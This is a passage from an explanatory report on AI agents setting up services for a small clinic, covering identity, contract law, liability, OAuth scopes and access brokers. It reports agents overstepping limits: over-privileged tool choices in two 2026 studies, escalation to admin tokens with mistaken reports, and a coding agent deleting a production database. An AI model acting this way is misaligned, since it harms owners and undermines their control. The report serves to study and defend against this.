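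Meunier and Major are explicit about the limits of this result. A valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol doesn't authenticate human users or cover delegation. An operator can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again at another. The draft is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. The Paypers reports that SEON checks the signature "to confirm which provider operates the agent", which is a stronger claim than the draft makes. SEON may be able to do this by combining the signature with its own list of which company is behind each address.

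Web Bot Auth therefore supplies none of the four facts about the clinic. It could still help the clinic indirectly, because a website that can recognise a reputable agent service might stop blocking it along with the spammers. However, a large service signs requests for many customers, and the signature doesn't distinguish the dentist from a fraudster who uses the same product. If the website blocks the service's address because of the fraudster, it blocks the dentist too. The service would have to police its own customers for websites to keep trusting its signature, which may be a good outcome but gives a few companies a lot of discretion.

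### Who gets shut out, and who collects the data

These checks could make it harder for legitimate agents to work. If websites accept only signatures they already recognise, new agent makers and developers who run agents on their own computers will have trouble getting access. Checks on people can also reduce privacy. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider that handles every login can see which services a user's agents visit and build a profile of the user. Liveness checks also record the user's face, and the dentist who wanted to send appointment reminders may reasonably ask why a hosting company's contractor needs to film her.

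Sumsub and SEON reply that most platforms already block automation by default, so selective checks let more agents through. Meunier and Major similarly reply that their protocol lets small agent makers publish a key today without any prior relationship with a website. To protect privacy, South and colleagues suggest giving users a different pseudonym at each service, or credentials they can present without contacting the identity provider each time. They admit that pseudonyms make the system more complicated.

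These replies are only partly convincing. A newcomer can publish a key, but under the draft each website is free to ignore it. Selective checks protect privacy only if providers are selective. A face scan might be justified for an account that can take payments from the public, but not for a free account that stores staff photographs. Checking the public register is often better, since the provider can answer the question about the business without scanning the dentist's face.

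### Who is bound when the agent clicks "accept"

Before a business can use WhatsApp's Cloud API, someone has to accept Meta's terms "on behalf of your business" through a banner in WhatsApp Manager. If the clinic's agent accepts the terms in the owner's browser without asking her, she never sees them.

In the United States, a business can't escape terms of service that its AI agent accepted just because no human read them. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that states adopt individually, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* and West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* both contain the rule about two electronic agents in almost identical words. According to Proskauer's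 *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. New York has its own statute that also makes electronic contracts enforceable (Troutman Pepper, 2021). The drafters finished the model law in 1999 and can't have been thinking of language models, but its wording is broad enough to cover them.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2011), nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, which is what matters for the clinic. Courts have to decide that under the general law, and their decision will often depend on the evidence that providers collect at sign-up.

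Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in two cases. If the owner signed in to Meta, granted the agent the Manage scope and asked it to set up WhatsApp, Meta has a strong argument that the acceptance of its terms counts as hers. If a stranger told an agent to open an account with the clinic's email address, the clinic should owe nothing because it played no part.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent goes beyond its instructions, for example by accepting a paid plan when the owner told it to use only free services. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which applies to human agents, a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) can be responsible for something she never authorised if the other side reasonably believed that she had. The provider saw the owner's login and payment method but not her instruction, so it could argue that its belief was reasonable. South and colleagues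 think it uncertain how courts will adapt the doctrine to AI agents. They present their delegation token partly as a way to avoid the question, since a provider that could read the owner's limits in the token would have no excuse for ignoring them.

The Uniform Act also gives some relief for mistakes, but perhaps not to the clinic. According to South and colleagues, an individual who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent may be able to undo the result if the system gave her no reasonable way to correct it. The rule could help an owner who types 100 instead of 10 on a provider's order page. If her own agent orders 100, she made no error herself and would have to argue that the rule still protects her.

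These statutes permit contracts made through software but don't force a private company to accept one. The E-SIGN Act doesn't require private parties to use or accept electronic records or signatures. A provider can therefore require a human to click, as Cloudflare does for its terms.

The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 obliges member states to allow most contracts to be made electronically, but it has no rule like section 14 for electronic agents. Whether an agent's click binds the clinic would depend on national contract law. Australian law is closer to the American position. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a provision of the country's Electronic Transactions Act under which a contract between automated systems isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed each action. The United Nations trade-law commission published a model law on automated contracting in 2024,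 which countries can choose to adopt.

Providers can also address this in their own terms. Meta, for example, declares both the user and her agent bound by its Platform Terms. This has little legal force against the agent, because an AI agent has no legal personality, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, so Meta can't sue it or collect money from it. But the terms also make the user responsible for ensuring that any agent or other system that receives data from Meta's servers respects the limits on keeping data, the list of prohibited uses, and the duty to be open with end users. A dentist who uses an agent can therefore be responsible for its compliance with a data retention limit she has never heard of.

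### Who bears the loss

Suppose the agent invents a registration number, Meta suspends the account, and the clinic loses 3,000 dollars to missed appointments before anyone fixes the problem. The clinic, the company that makes the agent, or Meta could bear that loss.

Meta probably won't be liable, because the false number came from the clinic's side and the clinic accepted responsibility for its agent. The clinic would have a stronger case if Meta's own software had failed, for example by letting in someone who wasn't an administrator of the app. Even then, the clinic would have to overcome any limits on liability it had accepted in the terms.

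The one decided case that South and colleagues discuss supports the same conclusion, although it concerned a chatbot and not a setup agent. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a customer. A Canadian tribunal disagreed, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for what it told people. The clinic would be in the airline's position if it told Meta or a patient that the mistake was the agent's and not its own. The decision doesn't address whether the business can recover its money from the software supplier, because the dispute was between the airline and its customer.

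That question depends first on the contract between the clinic and the agent's maker. Standard software terms commonly disclaim accuracy and cap damages, often at an amount tied to what the customer has paid. If the clinic pays 20 dollars a month and the cap is a year's fees, it could recover at most 240 of its 3,000 dollars. A freelance specialist who invented a registration number might well have to pay the whole amount, and might carry insurance for it. This difference in liability matters when an owner compares the prices of an agent and a specialist.

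Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Ordinary legal principles can still apply, as they did in the Air Canada case, which the tribunal decided without a special framework. But those principles can have odd results when the agent is software.

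The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose argument *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises, notes that under agency law, a principal's liability for harm that an AI agent does to others depends on how much control the principal exercises. If an agent entered the wrong webhook address and sent patients' messages to a stranger, a clinic that supervised it closely could be more exposed to liability than one that let it run unattended. The rule could therefore reward carelessness. Kolt would instead divide liability among those who design, deploy and use agents, according to how well each could have prevented the harm and can afford to repair it.

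Under that approach, the clinic would probably carry less of the 3,000 dollars than it does now. The agent's maker could have trained the agent to ask when it lacks a number, and it has far more money than the clinic. Only the owner knew the right number, but she may never have seen the wrong one. The counterargument is that if makers had to cover their customers' lost business, they would charge more or refuse to offer setup, and small firms without technical staff would lose the most.

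The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, does not fully fill the gap. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from defects even without proof of negligence. But only natural persons can claim, so a clinic that operates as a company cannot. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. Lost income from missed appointments is covered only if it results from damage that the directive covers.

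The Directive could still cover some losses from the clinic's project. If the owner trades under her own name and a defective agent wipes her family photographs while tidying up a laptop, she may have a claim under the Directive for the photographs, but not for the appointment records on the same laptop.

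## How permissions are granted and how agents use them

If the clinic can't recover its losses from the agent's maker, it has a good reason to limit what the agent can do. The main limit is the permission the owner grants when she connects the agent to a provider. The usual rule is least privilege: software should have only the access its task needs. OAuth, the standard behind most consent screens, makes this rule hard to follow in setup work because the owner has to choose between kinds of action when she wants one particular thing done.

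### From the consent screen to the access token

When the owner connects her agent to one of Meta's MCP servers, the OAuth grant goes roughly like this:

1. Her AI application opens a Meta sign-in page in her browser and identifies itself to Meta.
2. She signs in on Meta's own page and selects the apps on the consent screen.
3. Meta sends her browser back to the AI application with a short-lived code. The application sends the code to Meta and gets an access token in return.
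4. The application attaches the token to every request the agent makes. Meta checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the kind of action requested.

The exchange in step 3 happens in the background. On Meta's companion server for developers, the owner doesn't have to copy an app's ID or secret key, but she must sign in again whenever she restarts the AI application, according to PPC Land.

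*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains that a token expresses consent, a scope and a duration. It doesn't contain the owner's instruction. She typed "set up WhatsApp reminders for our patients" into the AI application, and Meta receives only the requests the agent makes afterwards. Ibrahim and Li also point out that a token's contents stay fixed after the provider issues it. The permission therefore doesn't shrink when the agent finishes the part of the job that needed it.

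After the consent screen, Meta lets the owner switch each app between the Read and Manage scopes in her Facebook settings, and it advises keeping an app at Read unless an agent needs to make changes. She could leave the agent on Read while it inspects the existing settings, switch to Manage for the half hour in which it changes them, and then switch back. But she has to remember to switch back just after the reminders have started working, when she has no other reason to open Meta's settings. Meta also recommends reviewing connected servers "every few months", so a forgotten Manage permission could last that long even if she follows the advice.

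### Why a scope is wider than the task

On the companion server, Manage is about as narrow as such a scope can be. PPC Land reported that the server had ten tools at launch, and Manage added only the ability to create, update and delete webhook subscriptions. Suppose the clinic's app already has a subscription that passes patients' messages to the booking software, and the owner asks the agent to subscribe to notices about the account as well. The agent needs Manage to do that, but Manage would also let it delete the existing subscription, and patients' messages would then stop reaching the booking software.

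The Manage permission could also widen after a user has granted it. Meta warned at launch that the set of tools might change, and any new tool that alters an app's settings would presumably come under Manage.

WhatsApp's own permissions are broader. Creating a message template requires the whatsapp_business_management permission, according to Meta's reference page for templates, and the same permission covers phone numbers, according to Meta's guide for partners. A clinic that has used WhatsApp for a year may have a dozen approved templates for things such as cancellations and six-month check-ups. An agent allowed to create another template can presumably delete all the existing ones, and it can also manage the phone number's settings.

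A developer can use a Meta debugging tool to list a token's permissions and could confirm, for example, that the agent's token can't send messages. But the list would be the same whether the owner had asked the agent to add one template or replace all the old ones.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the difference between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". If a user asks an agent to make that transfer, the bank can only ask her whether the agent may make transfers. She has to say yes or give up on the task, and if she says yes, the bank isn't told to limit the agent to 100 dollars or to Bob.

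Sharma and colleagues think that offering finer scopes, such as one for transfers of up to 500 dollars, won't work. The number of scopes would multiply with every detail that matters (amount, recipient, date), and someone would have to divide continuous amounts into bands. Some details also aren't known yet when the user gives consent. In their example, the user asks for a transfer of a quarter of a bank balance, which nobody has looked up at that point. Similarly, a consent screen couldn't have shown the address for the clinic's webhook, which will receive patients' replies, because that address doesn't exist until the agent has put a program online at the hosting company.

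Sharma and colleagues also distinguish an instruction from a spending limit. If a company caps its agent at 500 dollars per transaction and a user tells the agent to pay 100, the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay 499. Stripe's default limit of 100 dollars a month per provider is likewise far more than an agent needs to follow an instruction to buy one ten-dollar domain. The limit reduces the damage a mistake can do, but Stripe and Cloudflare can't use it to tell whether the agent has made one.

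Giving agents more access than they need would matter little if they didn't use the excess. A clinic owner who gives her accountant the login for the clinic's bank account also hands over more access than the job requires, and it usually turns out fine. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents show similar restraint.

### Do agents take more access than they need?

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 2,143 requests about email, online shops and files. In the first test, a model read a request and short descriptions of 20 "skills", then picked one. A skill is a written guide to a type of task and its limits. In the second test, the model received a skill's full text and a list of 56 or 62 tools, then picked the tools it would use. Each skill and tool had a privilege level, from observation only to bulk or administrative control, but the models couldn't see these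 levels.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the broader options tempting. Many requests had both a narrow and a broad solution, and the broad one typically needed fewer details. For instance, a narrow tool might require a folder name and a file name, while a broad one would act on everything. In the skill test, the researchers did not tell the models to choose the least powerful option.

The table shows six of the ten models. The published results don't include the "too little" column, which is what remains after the other three outcomes of the tool test.

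| Model | Skill test: failed | Tool test: too much | Tool test: no usable answer | Tool test: too little | Tool test: exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 45.0% | 0.2% | 28.9% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 56.0% | 0.8% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 61.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 47.9% | 14.6% | 17.1% | 20.4% |
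| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 43.8% | 22.8% | 18.2% | 15.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best in the skill test and still failed on more than a third of the requests, nearly always by choosing a skill with more privilege than it needed. Li and colleagues found failure especially severe under three conditions that are common in ordinary use and don't involve an attacker:

- The request is incomplete. "Set up WhatsApp for the clinic" leaves it to the agent to decide how much access that takes.
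- The broader option is more convenient. Failure rates reached 92.0% when a request had a narrow solution in several steps but a broad skill or tool looked faster or simpler. Meta's admin system user, which needs no account-by-account grants, is a comparable shortcut.
- The request is close to the limit of what the skill allows. Failure rates reached 96.0% when the skill's text stated which actions it permitted and the models picked tools beyond them.

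Li and colleagues write that even the best model fails on over 85% of requests when both tests count together, but this figure needs careful reading. The success rate is 14.3%, which is the share of exactly right skills (54.8%) multiplied by the share of exactly right tools (26.1%), so a model that chose too little fails as well as one that chose too much. The tool test also counts an answer as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the minimal set, whether that is an unnecessary read-only tool or one with administrator powers. The models only named tools and didn't run any.

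In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simulated scenarios in which an agent had up to five turns to complete a task. Each scenario had six tools, three with low privilege and three with high. Two AI models and then human experts checked that any one of the six could do the job alone. The simulation made some calls to the low-privilege tools fail for reasons unrelated to permission, such as a connection error. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which an agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

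Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

The temporary failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in another 13, and after trying two in another 35. So 48 of its 53 lapses followed failures that had nothing to do with its level of privilege. This is worrying for setup, where such failures are common. If Meta's server is slow to respond while the clinic's agent is using an employee token, the agent may decide that it needs an admin token, get one, and find that the next request works because the server has recovered. The owner would then have an admin token that the task didn't require, and the agent would mistakenly report that the employee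 role wasn't enough.

Of the study's eight domains, technical infrastructure is the closest to software setup, and its tasks produced some of the highest rates across models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which did well overall, the most frequent kind of excess was "temporal persistence", at 6.6% and 16.5% respectively. This seems to mean access that lasts longer than the task requires, as with a permanent token.

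The count may be a little unfair to agents. The tools all worked by design, but an agent that had just seen two of them fail couldn't know that the third would work. A human administrator might well have tried the powerful tool at that point too. The study didn't include human administrators, so it can't show whether agents escalate sooner than people do.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both studies. It failed on 40.3% of requests in FORTIS's skill test and chose tools with more privilege than necessary in 56.0% of the tool test, but in Yang and colleagues' scenarios it did so at most 7.1% of the time in any domain. Gemini 3 Flash shows a similar gap. The results probably differ partly because Yang and colleagues removed scenarios whose wording made the low-privilege tools look weak, while Li and colleagues built in reasons to prefer the broad option. Choosing one skill out of 20 overlapping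 ones is also harder than choosing among six tools that all work, so some of the failures in FORTIS may be misreadings rather than a preference for more privilege.

Neither study, therefore, shows how often agents overreach in general. But the difference between them suggests that a provider can influence the rate by how it describes and arranges its options. If Meta's tool for creating an employee system user required no more details than the one for creating an admin, an agent would have less reason to choose the admin.

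Neither study used a real provider's systems or tested account setup. Yang and colleagues do cite evidence from practice, a developer forum post about apps that were built with AI coding tools and seemed to work, but had overly permissive access controls or exposed users' private uploads. They present such reports as anecdotal. Readers also can't use such a post to separate an agent's choices from those of the person who accepted them.

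The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to use as little privilege as possible. Yang and colleagues found that this helped, but only to a limited extent once tools began to fail. General safety training didn't reliably carry over to the choice of tools either. They then trained agents to prefer low-privilege tools that were good enough and to escalate only when necessary. They report that this substantially reduced unnecessary use of high-privilege tools while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

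That result is encouraging, but only a company that trains the model can apply the remedy. The clinic can't retrain its agent, and Meta can't tell from a request whether the agent was trained this way. Even a well-trained agent still has the access and could misuse it if hostile text misleads it. The provider can help more, because it can refuse a request that the task doesn't call for.

### Tying permission to the task

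To refuse such a request, a provider needs to know more about the task than a scope can convey. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey dozens of proposed ways to supply this information. They contrast mechanisms that tie authority to specific operations with the emerging industry standards, including MCP's, which they describe as covering authentication and coarse scopes. MCP requires OAuth 2.1, which protects the exchange of tokens better than earlier versions, but Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth 2.1 treats delegation and scopes exactly as before.

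Meta already offers finer permissions for advertising. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) describes rules that define what an agent may do on a particular ad account or product catalogue. An advertiser can let an agent read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or ads, or can require approval for its actions. Since July 2026, software companies have been able to set these rules for many accounts at once. The rules still describe kinds of action, so they have the same basic limitation as scopes, but an equivalent for WhatsApp could let the clinic's agent create templates without letting it change or delete existing ones.

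Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let an application attach details to the permission it asks for. The consent screen could then show "create one template called appointment_reminder in this account" instead of "manage templates". The owner would know what she was approving, and Meta could reject anything else. Sharma and colleagues object that every call would then need its own permission, which amounts to asking the user to confirm each step. The extension also can't cover details that don't exist yet when the application asks for permission, such as the webhook address.

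Another OAuth extension, Token Exchange, lets an application trade the user's token for one that names both the user and the software acting for her. If one of the clinic's templates disappeared, a provider that recorded both names could tell the owner whether she or her agent had deleted it. This matters more when agents pass work to each other, such as when the clinic's main agent hands the hosting job to a specialist agent. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should have their own identities rather than impersonate users, but they think OAuth handles such chains poorly because each further agent means another token nested inside the last. They propose that the provider check the whole chain of delegation at each request, including conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds". Each agent could pass on only part of the permissions it had received.

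In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed a delegation token that combines the two ideas by identifying the user and the agent and stating the limits on what the agent may do. They point out that a limit in a prompt reaches only the agent. If the owner tells her agent not to touch existing templates, Meta never sees the instruction and can't enforce it. They also suggest that an agent hold separate credentials for separate contexts. The dentist could then use the same agent for the clinic and her private affairs, and the clinic's credential wouldn't open her personal accounts.

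South and colleagues propose letting users write their limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into rules that a person can inspect. This is difficult for setup because each provider divides up its service differently. "Don't change anything that already exists" would need one translation for WhatsApp templates and another for a domain name's settings.

Sharma and colleagues go furthest by making the user's instruction the permission. The instruction goes to every provider involved, and each uses a language model to work out in advance which requests it should receive if the agent follows the instruction faithfully. The provider accepts only those requests and asks the user about any others. When one provider's answer determines a later request to another, the first provider signs the answer so that the agent can't alter it. If the instruction is to pay a quarter of a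 bank balance and the balance is 400 dollars, a payment of 100 dollars goes through but one of 101 doesn't.

This would solve a problem that scopes can't. Suppose the owner's instruction is to put the message-handling program online at Cloudflare and have WhatsApp send patients' replies there. Meta would expect one request that sets the webhook to the address Cloudflare had returned, with Cloudflare's signature on it. An agent that entered a different address, by mistake or because someone had manipulated it, couldn't supply the signature. According to PPC Land, Meta currently requires a live address that passes Meta's own verification step. That catches many typing errors, but an attacker who runs the server at that address can presumably pass the check.

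In tests, the design accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper requests. Sharma and colleagues had made the improper requests by changing details, substituting tools or skipping conditions. The tasks covered banking, workplace chat, travel, office work and shopping. These results are a good sign, but the designers built the benchmark themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a test by someone trying to break the system.

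A bigger concern for setup is that Sharma and colleagues assume the instruction is unambiguous and the user has reviewed it carefully. "Set up WhatsApp reminders for our patients" states a clear goal, but it doesn't specify whether the booking software gets an admin or an employee system user, or whether its token lasts 60 days or never expires. Meta's language model would have to guess or get the answer from the owner, who may not know. Zhou and Zhang list this among the basic difficulties of the field. People grant authority before the plan is complete, and the agent fills in the rest as it goes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent first restate its understanding of the task for the user to confirm. That would help if the restatement included the role and the token's lifetime in words the owner can understand.

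The proposals ask very different amounts of providers:

| Measure | What the provider has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Read and Manage scopes | Sort its tools into two groups | In use on Meta's MCP servers |
| Rules for each account | Check every request against the account's rules | In use for Meta's ad accounts and catalogues |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Decide which details to accept, show them at consent and enforce them | Published OAuth extension, optional for providers |
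| Token Exchange | Issue tokens that name user and agent, and record both | Published OAuth extension, optional for providers |
| Delegation tokens | Verify the extra tokens and apply the limits they contain | Proposal by South and colleagues |
| Task-scoped authorization | Run a language model on each instruction, and sign and check data from other providers | Prototype by Sharma and colleagues |

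Some of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey may require less from the provider. MiniScope, for example, examines an agent's plan, selects the permissions the plan needs, and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. But Zhou and Zhang note that such systems depend on how finely someone has already divided the permissions. If the provider offers only Read and Manage, an agent that has to change anything will get Manage.

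### What narrower permissions cost

Each of these measures adds decisions, which in a three-person clinic usually fall to the owner. If Meta required a separate permission for each action, she would have to go through seven consent screens before the agent got to the hosting company, one each for the account, the number, its registration, the template, the webhook, the system user and the token. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. They argue that users can't realistically check so many requests and will switch on automatic approval, which leaves them less protected than if they had read a single screen.

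Narrow permissions also stall tasks. In the FORTIS tool test, the three models with the lowest failure rates, Qwen 3.6-Max, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, also chose too little access most often, in 26.5% to 28.9% of requests. This is partly because the shares have to add up to 100%, but an agent that takes too little access won't finish the job. The owner may come back from a patient to find that setup stopped 40 minutes ago because the agent lacked a permission. After this has happened twice, she will probably grant every permission at the start.

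Good error messages can reduce this problem. Meta's reference page for templates lists separate codes for too many calls, an invalid token and missing permissions, so an agent can tell whether to wait, ask the owner to sign in again or request the one missing permission. Yang and colleagues' agents also received error messages, but many escalated anyway, so it would help if providers included the recommended next step in the message.

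Adjusting an agent's permissions over time might help more than defining ever-finer scopes. Levitan and Patel recommend starting an account in a read-only or approval-required mode and widening the agent's permissions as confidence grows. This makes sense for an advertising agency that will use the same agent for years. Setup calls for the opposite schedule, because the agent needs the most access on the first afternoon and very little afterwards. A Manage permission that expired after two hours would suit the clinic well, and the owner wouldn't have to remember to remove it.

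Providers could also separate permission to delete from permission to create. An agent that sets up reminders for a new customer has little reason to delete anything, and an extra template is easier to deal with than a missing one. The change would add one line to the consent screen. It is much cruder than task-scoped authorization and wouldn't stop an agent from creating the wrong thing. But a provider could introduce it without running a language model or reaching an agreement with anyone else.

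Until providers do something like this, the owner can get part of the benefit by selecting only the app the agent needs, following Meta's advice to keep experimental agents away from apps in live use, and setting a phone reminder to switch the scope back to Read. Switching back limits what the agent can do from then on, but does not affect a permanent token it has already created for the booking software.

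## Accounts, keys and roles that the setup itself creates

Scopes limit what an agent may ask a provider to do, but they don't limit how much authority, such as a permanent token, the agent gets back. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine in a provider's data centre. The price is right, the payment goes through and the receipt matches the order, but the provider returns an administrator credential that can also reach outside networks. Every check on the purchase passes because none of them covers what the credential can do. The provider may even have delivered exactly what the agent ordered, if the product comes with an administrator identity by default.

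Stricter checks on the purchase wouldn't show what access the machine has. The transaction record covers who made the request, under which permission, for what item, at what price and with what receipt, and it can be identical for a read-only machine and an administrator machine. A rule based only on that record therefore either lets in the administrator credential or rejects the harmless read-only machine. Somebody has to inspect what arrived, or the provider has to guarantee in advance a limit on what it can do.

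People miss this difference too. Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, had a token for adding and removing web domains at his hosting company, Railway. In April 2026, a coding agent working on another task found the token in an unrelated file and used it to delete PocketOS's production database. Crane said he didn't know the token could delete data and that Railway hadn't warned him when he created it, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. He later confirmed that the company had recovered the data. The details come mostly from Crane, who drew some criticism, as ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes. If he is right about the token, a credential created to manage domains had power over the whole account.

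### Six stages between a request and a working key

Zhu and Wang propose that activating a new resource should be a separate decision from buying or creating it. Their design puts a broker, a program that the agent doesn't control, between the agent and the provider. The broker enforces limits the owner sets for the task.

Suppose the clinic's owner allows one new token, which the booking software may use to send messages from the clinic's WhatsApp account and for nothing else. Meta doesn't offer this design, but the token would go through six stages:

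1. Propose. The agent asks for the token. The broker checks the request against the owner's limits and records it.
2. Reserve. The broker sets aside whatever the request will use up, such as money or part of a quota. For a free token, there is little to set aside.
3. Dispatch. The broker saves the request and sends it to Meta with a reference number, which Meta has to return with its reply. If the connection fails, the broker tries again with the same number, so that the clinic doesn't end up with two tokens.
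4. Quarantine. The new token goes into a vault that the agent can't open. It already exists, and would work for anyone who had it.
5. Resolve. The broker asks Meta what the token can actually do. A list of permissions isn't enough, because an admin's token and an employee's token can have the same permissions but reach different accounts. If Meta can't supply some necessary fact, the broker must assume the worst case or leave the token in the vault.
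6. Activate. The broker compares the token's real powers with the owner's limits. A token that reaches only the clinic's account passes. An admin token stays in the vault, even if the agent's request was correct.

The booking software then gets a "handle", a reference that works only through the broker. For each reminder, the broker checks the token again and issues a permit for that one message. If the owner changes the limits after the check but before the message goes out, the permit stops working.

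At stage 6, the broker also considers everything else active, because some limits apply only to combinations. For example, an owner might accept one program that reads patients' messages and another that edits the clinic's public website, but not a single program that does both, since it could put the messages online. A broker that checked each permission separately would give that program both permissions.

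Zhu and Wang require the limits to be "downward closed", meaning that if the limits allow a set of access rights, they must also allow any subset of it. Revoking a key can therefore never violate the limits. A rule that the clinic must always have a working token would not be downward closed, so the design handles such requirements separately.

### Free accounts and refunds

A spending limit doesn't restrict how many free accounts or workers an agent can set up. Zhu and Wang describe four aliases that each enrol a free worker when the owner's limits allow only one. The total price is zero, which is within any budget. Much of the clinic's setup is also free, so an agent that knows two of the clinic's email addresses could open two free Cloudinary accounts and get two working keys.

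To catch this, the broker has to identify both addresses as the clinic's. Zhu and Wang assume that it can look this up in a reliable record, and their broker refuses any request where the answer is unclear. It also keeps a single total for everything under the same owner and policy, so an agent can't restart the count by obtaining a second grant. The owner could easily give a broker a list of her addresses, but a provider that has only one of them can't keep a total across them all.

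Refunds cause a related problem. Suppose the agent buys a 15-dollar subscription that comes with an API key, gets a refund because it chose the wrong plan, and then buys the right one. If the provider didn't cancel the first key, the clinic has two working keys but has paid for only one subscription.

Zhu and Wang's design therefore records payment, delivery and authority separately. A refund changes only the payment record. The first key still counts towards the limit until authoritative evidence shows that nobody can use it. Neither the agent's word nor the deletion of a local copy is enough.

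### What cloud providers already check

Large cloud providers have had a narrower version of this rule for years. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a program running on a rented machine gets its permissions from a "role" attached to the machine. To start a machine with a role attached, a user needs permission to start the machine and a separate permission called PassRole. AWS gives the example of Alice, who isn't allowed to use Amazon's file storage. If she could attach a role with access to the storage, the machine could use it for her.

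An administrator can limit the PassRole permission to a list of approved roles. If they enter an asterisk instead, the user can attach any role in the account, according to AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance*. AWS advises against using the asterisk in most cases because it could lead to "unintended privilege escalation".

Google Cloud has a similar permission, called actAs, for attaching a service account, which is an identity for software. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* explains that starting a long-running job under such an identity requires permission to create the resource that runs it and actAs on the account. Several Google Cloud services used to skip the actAs check, and Google Cloud acknowledges that their users might have gained "elevated, non-obvious permissions". It now requires the check, except in some organisations that relied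 on the old behaviour and have not yet turned it off.

Defaults can weaken these rules. Google Cloud automatically gives some default service accounts the Editor role, which it calls "highly permissive" and doesn't recommend for production use. An agent with permission to use the default account could create a machine with far more access than the job needs by leaving the suggested setting unchanged.

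PassRole is simpler than a broker because an administrator approves the role beforehand, so nobody has to inspect the result each time. However, the approval is tied to the role's name, so if someone later adds powers to the role, everyone who may attach it can attach the stronger version. Somebody also has to write the roles and the list, and the clinic has no administrator to do it. Meta could do this work for small customers by letting agents create employee system users under the Manage scope and requiring a separate permission to create admin system users. The clinic would rarely need the second permission, and the owner would have reason to be suspicious if an agent asked for it.

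### How Zhu and Wang tested the broker

Zhu and Wang wrote 60 test cases, twelve each for paid services, API quotas, computers, credentials and child agents. Their program accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The unsafe cases included a credential that granted more access than its product description stated, orders split across aliases, and permissions that changed between approval and use. The program stopped 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten only when the agent tried to use the resource, so a single check at activation would have missed a quarter of the unsafe cases. A second program, written separately to check the records, agreed with the first on every case.

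They also ran six simpler checks, including one that looked only at the price and another only at the OAuth scope. Each check accepted all 60 cases, including the 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang had built the cases to pass these checks, and they point out that the result isn't a failure rate for real payment or OAuth systems.

One test used real containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. The broker created each container without starting it, inspected its settings, and started it only if they still matched the approval. All ten acceptable configurations ran, and none of the ten unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised start. Another test, with 18 cases, passed requests through parts of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start.

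These results show that the broker follows its rules in cases that its designers constructed and tested themselves. The researchers scripted the requests and used no AI model, so the tests can't show how often an agent would ask for too much, or whether it could finish a clinic's setup after the broker refused a token. The paper is also a preprint.

Zhu and Wang also checked 32 parts of public material for the 39 facts that a broker needs before it can activate something. Of these parts, 28 came from four protocols for agents (including MCP) and four from a benchmark of AI self-replication. No part supplied all 39 facts, and in 1,230 of the 1,248 checks the fact was unavailable. The audit shows that a broker can't rely on these protocols alone and would have to get most of its information from each provider. The gaps aren't surprising, since the 39 facts come from Zhu and Wang's own design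 and the protocols were written for other purposes.

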